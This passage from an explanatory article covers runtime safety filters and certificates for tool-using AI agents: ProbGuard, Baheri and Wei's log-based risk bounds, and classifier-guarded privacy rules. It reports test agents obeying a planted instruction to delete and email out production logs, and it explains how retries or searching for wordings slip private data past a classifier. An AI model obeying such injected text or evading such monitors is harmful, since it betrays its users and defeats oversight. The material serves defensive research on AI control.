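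The probabilities also depend on which agent produced the traces, which tasks it received and which conditions the experts chose. A chain fitted to one model may be wrong for its successor. If the experts left out a condition, collecting more traces cannot correct for the omission.

Wang and colleagues used only 30 traces per scenario. According to their analysis, keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 traces in the driving tests, where they left out the added 1, and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent. Their results therefore show how useful the warnings were but don't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate.

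In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation and no false alarms on safe runs. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but every safe run then triggered an alarm. For the household agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the researchers compared stopping the run with adding a warning to the model's prompt:

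| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A warning keeps the agent more useful because the model can correct itself, for example by turning off the stove before it leaves the kitchen. But the model can ignore the warning, so a warning does not guarantee any invariant.

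### A certificate for any model, from ordinary logs

ProbGuard's estimates describe one agent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) uses logs to bound the risk for every model that operates behind a given filter, which lists the permitted actions for each abstract state.

They model the tools and their environment as a system with unknown probabilities. The model rests on these assumptions:

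- An engineer chooses conditions that capture everything relevant to what happens next. Given these conditions and the action, the rest of the conversation makes no difference.
- The engineer also lists every possible outcome of each action in each state, although not how likely it is.
- The outcome does not depend on which model requested the action.
- Unsafe states are permanent, as when the agent has deleted a database.
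- An action called HALT is always permitted. It hands control to a person and ends the run safely.

HALT covers the case where every other action is unsafe. Relying on it is reasonable for an agent that manages files, but stopping is not always safe for a car on a motorway.

The logs supply frequencies for the outcomes. For each state and action, the method uses a fixed number n of recorded outcomes, which the analyst has to choose before seeing the data. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

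β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ))

where k is the number of listed outcomes, which must be at least two, and R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one outcome. If the log contains fewer than n outcomes for a pair, the method allows any probabilities for it.

The risk bound then comes from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the run. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, the bound for a safe state is

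Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions and plausible probabilities P of Σ P(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The calculation thus assumes that the model always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the true probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the data. If the result for a run of T steps is 2%, then with confidence 1 − δ, any model behind the filter has at most a 2% chance of causing harm in such a run.

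Suppose an action has two listed outcomes, one harmless and one harmful, and all 4,000 recorded uses were harmless. With R = 20 and δ = 5%, β is about 0.058. Any increase in the chance of harm lowers the chance of the harmless outcome equally, so the chance of harm can be at most half of β, or 2.9%. Over ten uses, the risk could reach about 25%. The method therefore needs either more data or a filter that forbids the action. An algorithm removes actions one at a time until the bound falls within the chosen budget.

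If an action never appears in the logs, any one of its listed outcomes could have probability one. The filter therefore forbids the action if one of those outcomes leads to harm, even though no harm has ever occurred. This avoids the usual mistake of treating unrecorded dangers as impossible, but the guarantee fails if the engineer's list omits a harmful outcome. A bound of exactly zero depends only on the lists, because it requires that no listed outcome of any permitted action can lead to harm within the horizon.

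Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built filters from 100 separate datasets for each of two sample sizes, and the true risk was below the certified bound every time. With 12,000 episodes, the bound was pessimistic, averaging 7.4% while the true risk averaged 0.8%.

They then built a small file system in which the agent has to change a production file after obtaining confirmation. A scripted agent that never did anything dangerous produced 4,000 episodes of logs. From these logs, the researchers built their own filter and four alternatives, and tested each against an adversary that tries to cause harm:

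| Filter | Certified risk | Adversary causes harm | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian estimate with 95% credibility | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |

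The last two filters certified zero risk because the logs contained no harm. The scripted agent's certificate was correct for that agent but did not transfer to another.

Finally, the researchers tested the filter built from the scripted agent's logs on language models. They used three Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the filter blocked a call, the harness prompted the model again, but it halted the run at the fourth blocked call in a row.

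Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in between 0% and 84.7% of episodes. With it, none caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. The effect on usefulness varied:

- The 7-billion-parameter model, at its less random setting, fell for 31 of the 39 attacks without the filter. The filter blocked all the planted deletions, and task success stayed at 55.3%.
- The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked this, the model went back for the confirmation, and its success rose from 3.3% to 38.7% at the same setting.
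- The smallest model, also at that setting, always began with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

The first assumption, that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant, is hard to verify. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helps to predict the next one, and found no sign of this in their file system. When they removed the condition that records confirmation, the test detected a problem in only four of seven cases, so passing it does not prove that the conditions are well chosen. If history can still shift the outcome probabilities by a total of up to η, the bound for T steps rises by at most T·η/2. With η = 0.02 and ten steps, the increase is at most 10 percentage points.

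### When the condition needs a classifier

These guarantees assume that software can check whether a condition holds. Two comparisons are enough to check 0 ≤ r ≤ b, but no comparable formula exists for "the agent discloses no private information", because the same street address may be public when it belongs to a shop and private when it belongs to a patient.

One solution is to enforce a simpler rule about tools. Agent-C can require the agent to authenticate a user before looking up a social security number, and this rule holds for every model output. However, the rule doesn't stop the model from repeating a number it read in an email, or from describing a patient so precisely that readers can identify them without a name.

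Another solution is a classifier that labels each outgoing message as private or not. If the harness blocks every message labelled private, then "no message labelled private leaves the system" is an invariant. But the intended condition, that no private message leaves the system, fails whenever the classifier misses one. The learned barriers of BarrierSteer can likewise differ from the conditions they are meant to represent.

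Retries widen the gap. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of private messages and its errors are independent. If the harness lets the model rephrase a blocked message and stops at the fourth refusal, the chance that a private message gets through rises to 3.9%. With 100 attempts it would be 63%, and an attacker who can search for a wording the classifier misses does not have to rely on chance.

Language models that judge other models' actions make many mistakes even when the rules are exact. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, open-weight agents guarded by one such model, DynaGuard, complied with the rules in 73.8% of cases on average. In He and colleagues' tests, 60% to 91% of runs were free of violations when a second language model judged each action. Code can check these rules, which cover matters such as the order of calls, and there is little reason to expect fewer errors when a rule is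 vague.

A harness can avoid the classifier by enforcing a stricter condition that it can compute. For example, it could block all outgoing messages once the model has read a private record, since anything the model writes afterwards might depend on that record. If the harness controls every channel out of the system, this prevents any model from disclosing the record, but it also stops the agent from emailing customers about their own orders. The harness could allow messages to a customer's verified address if the model has read no one else's record.
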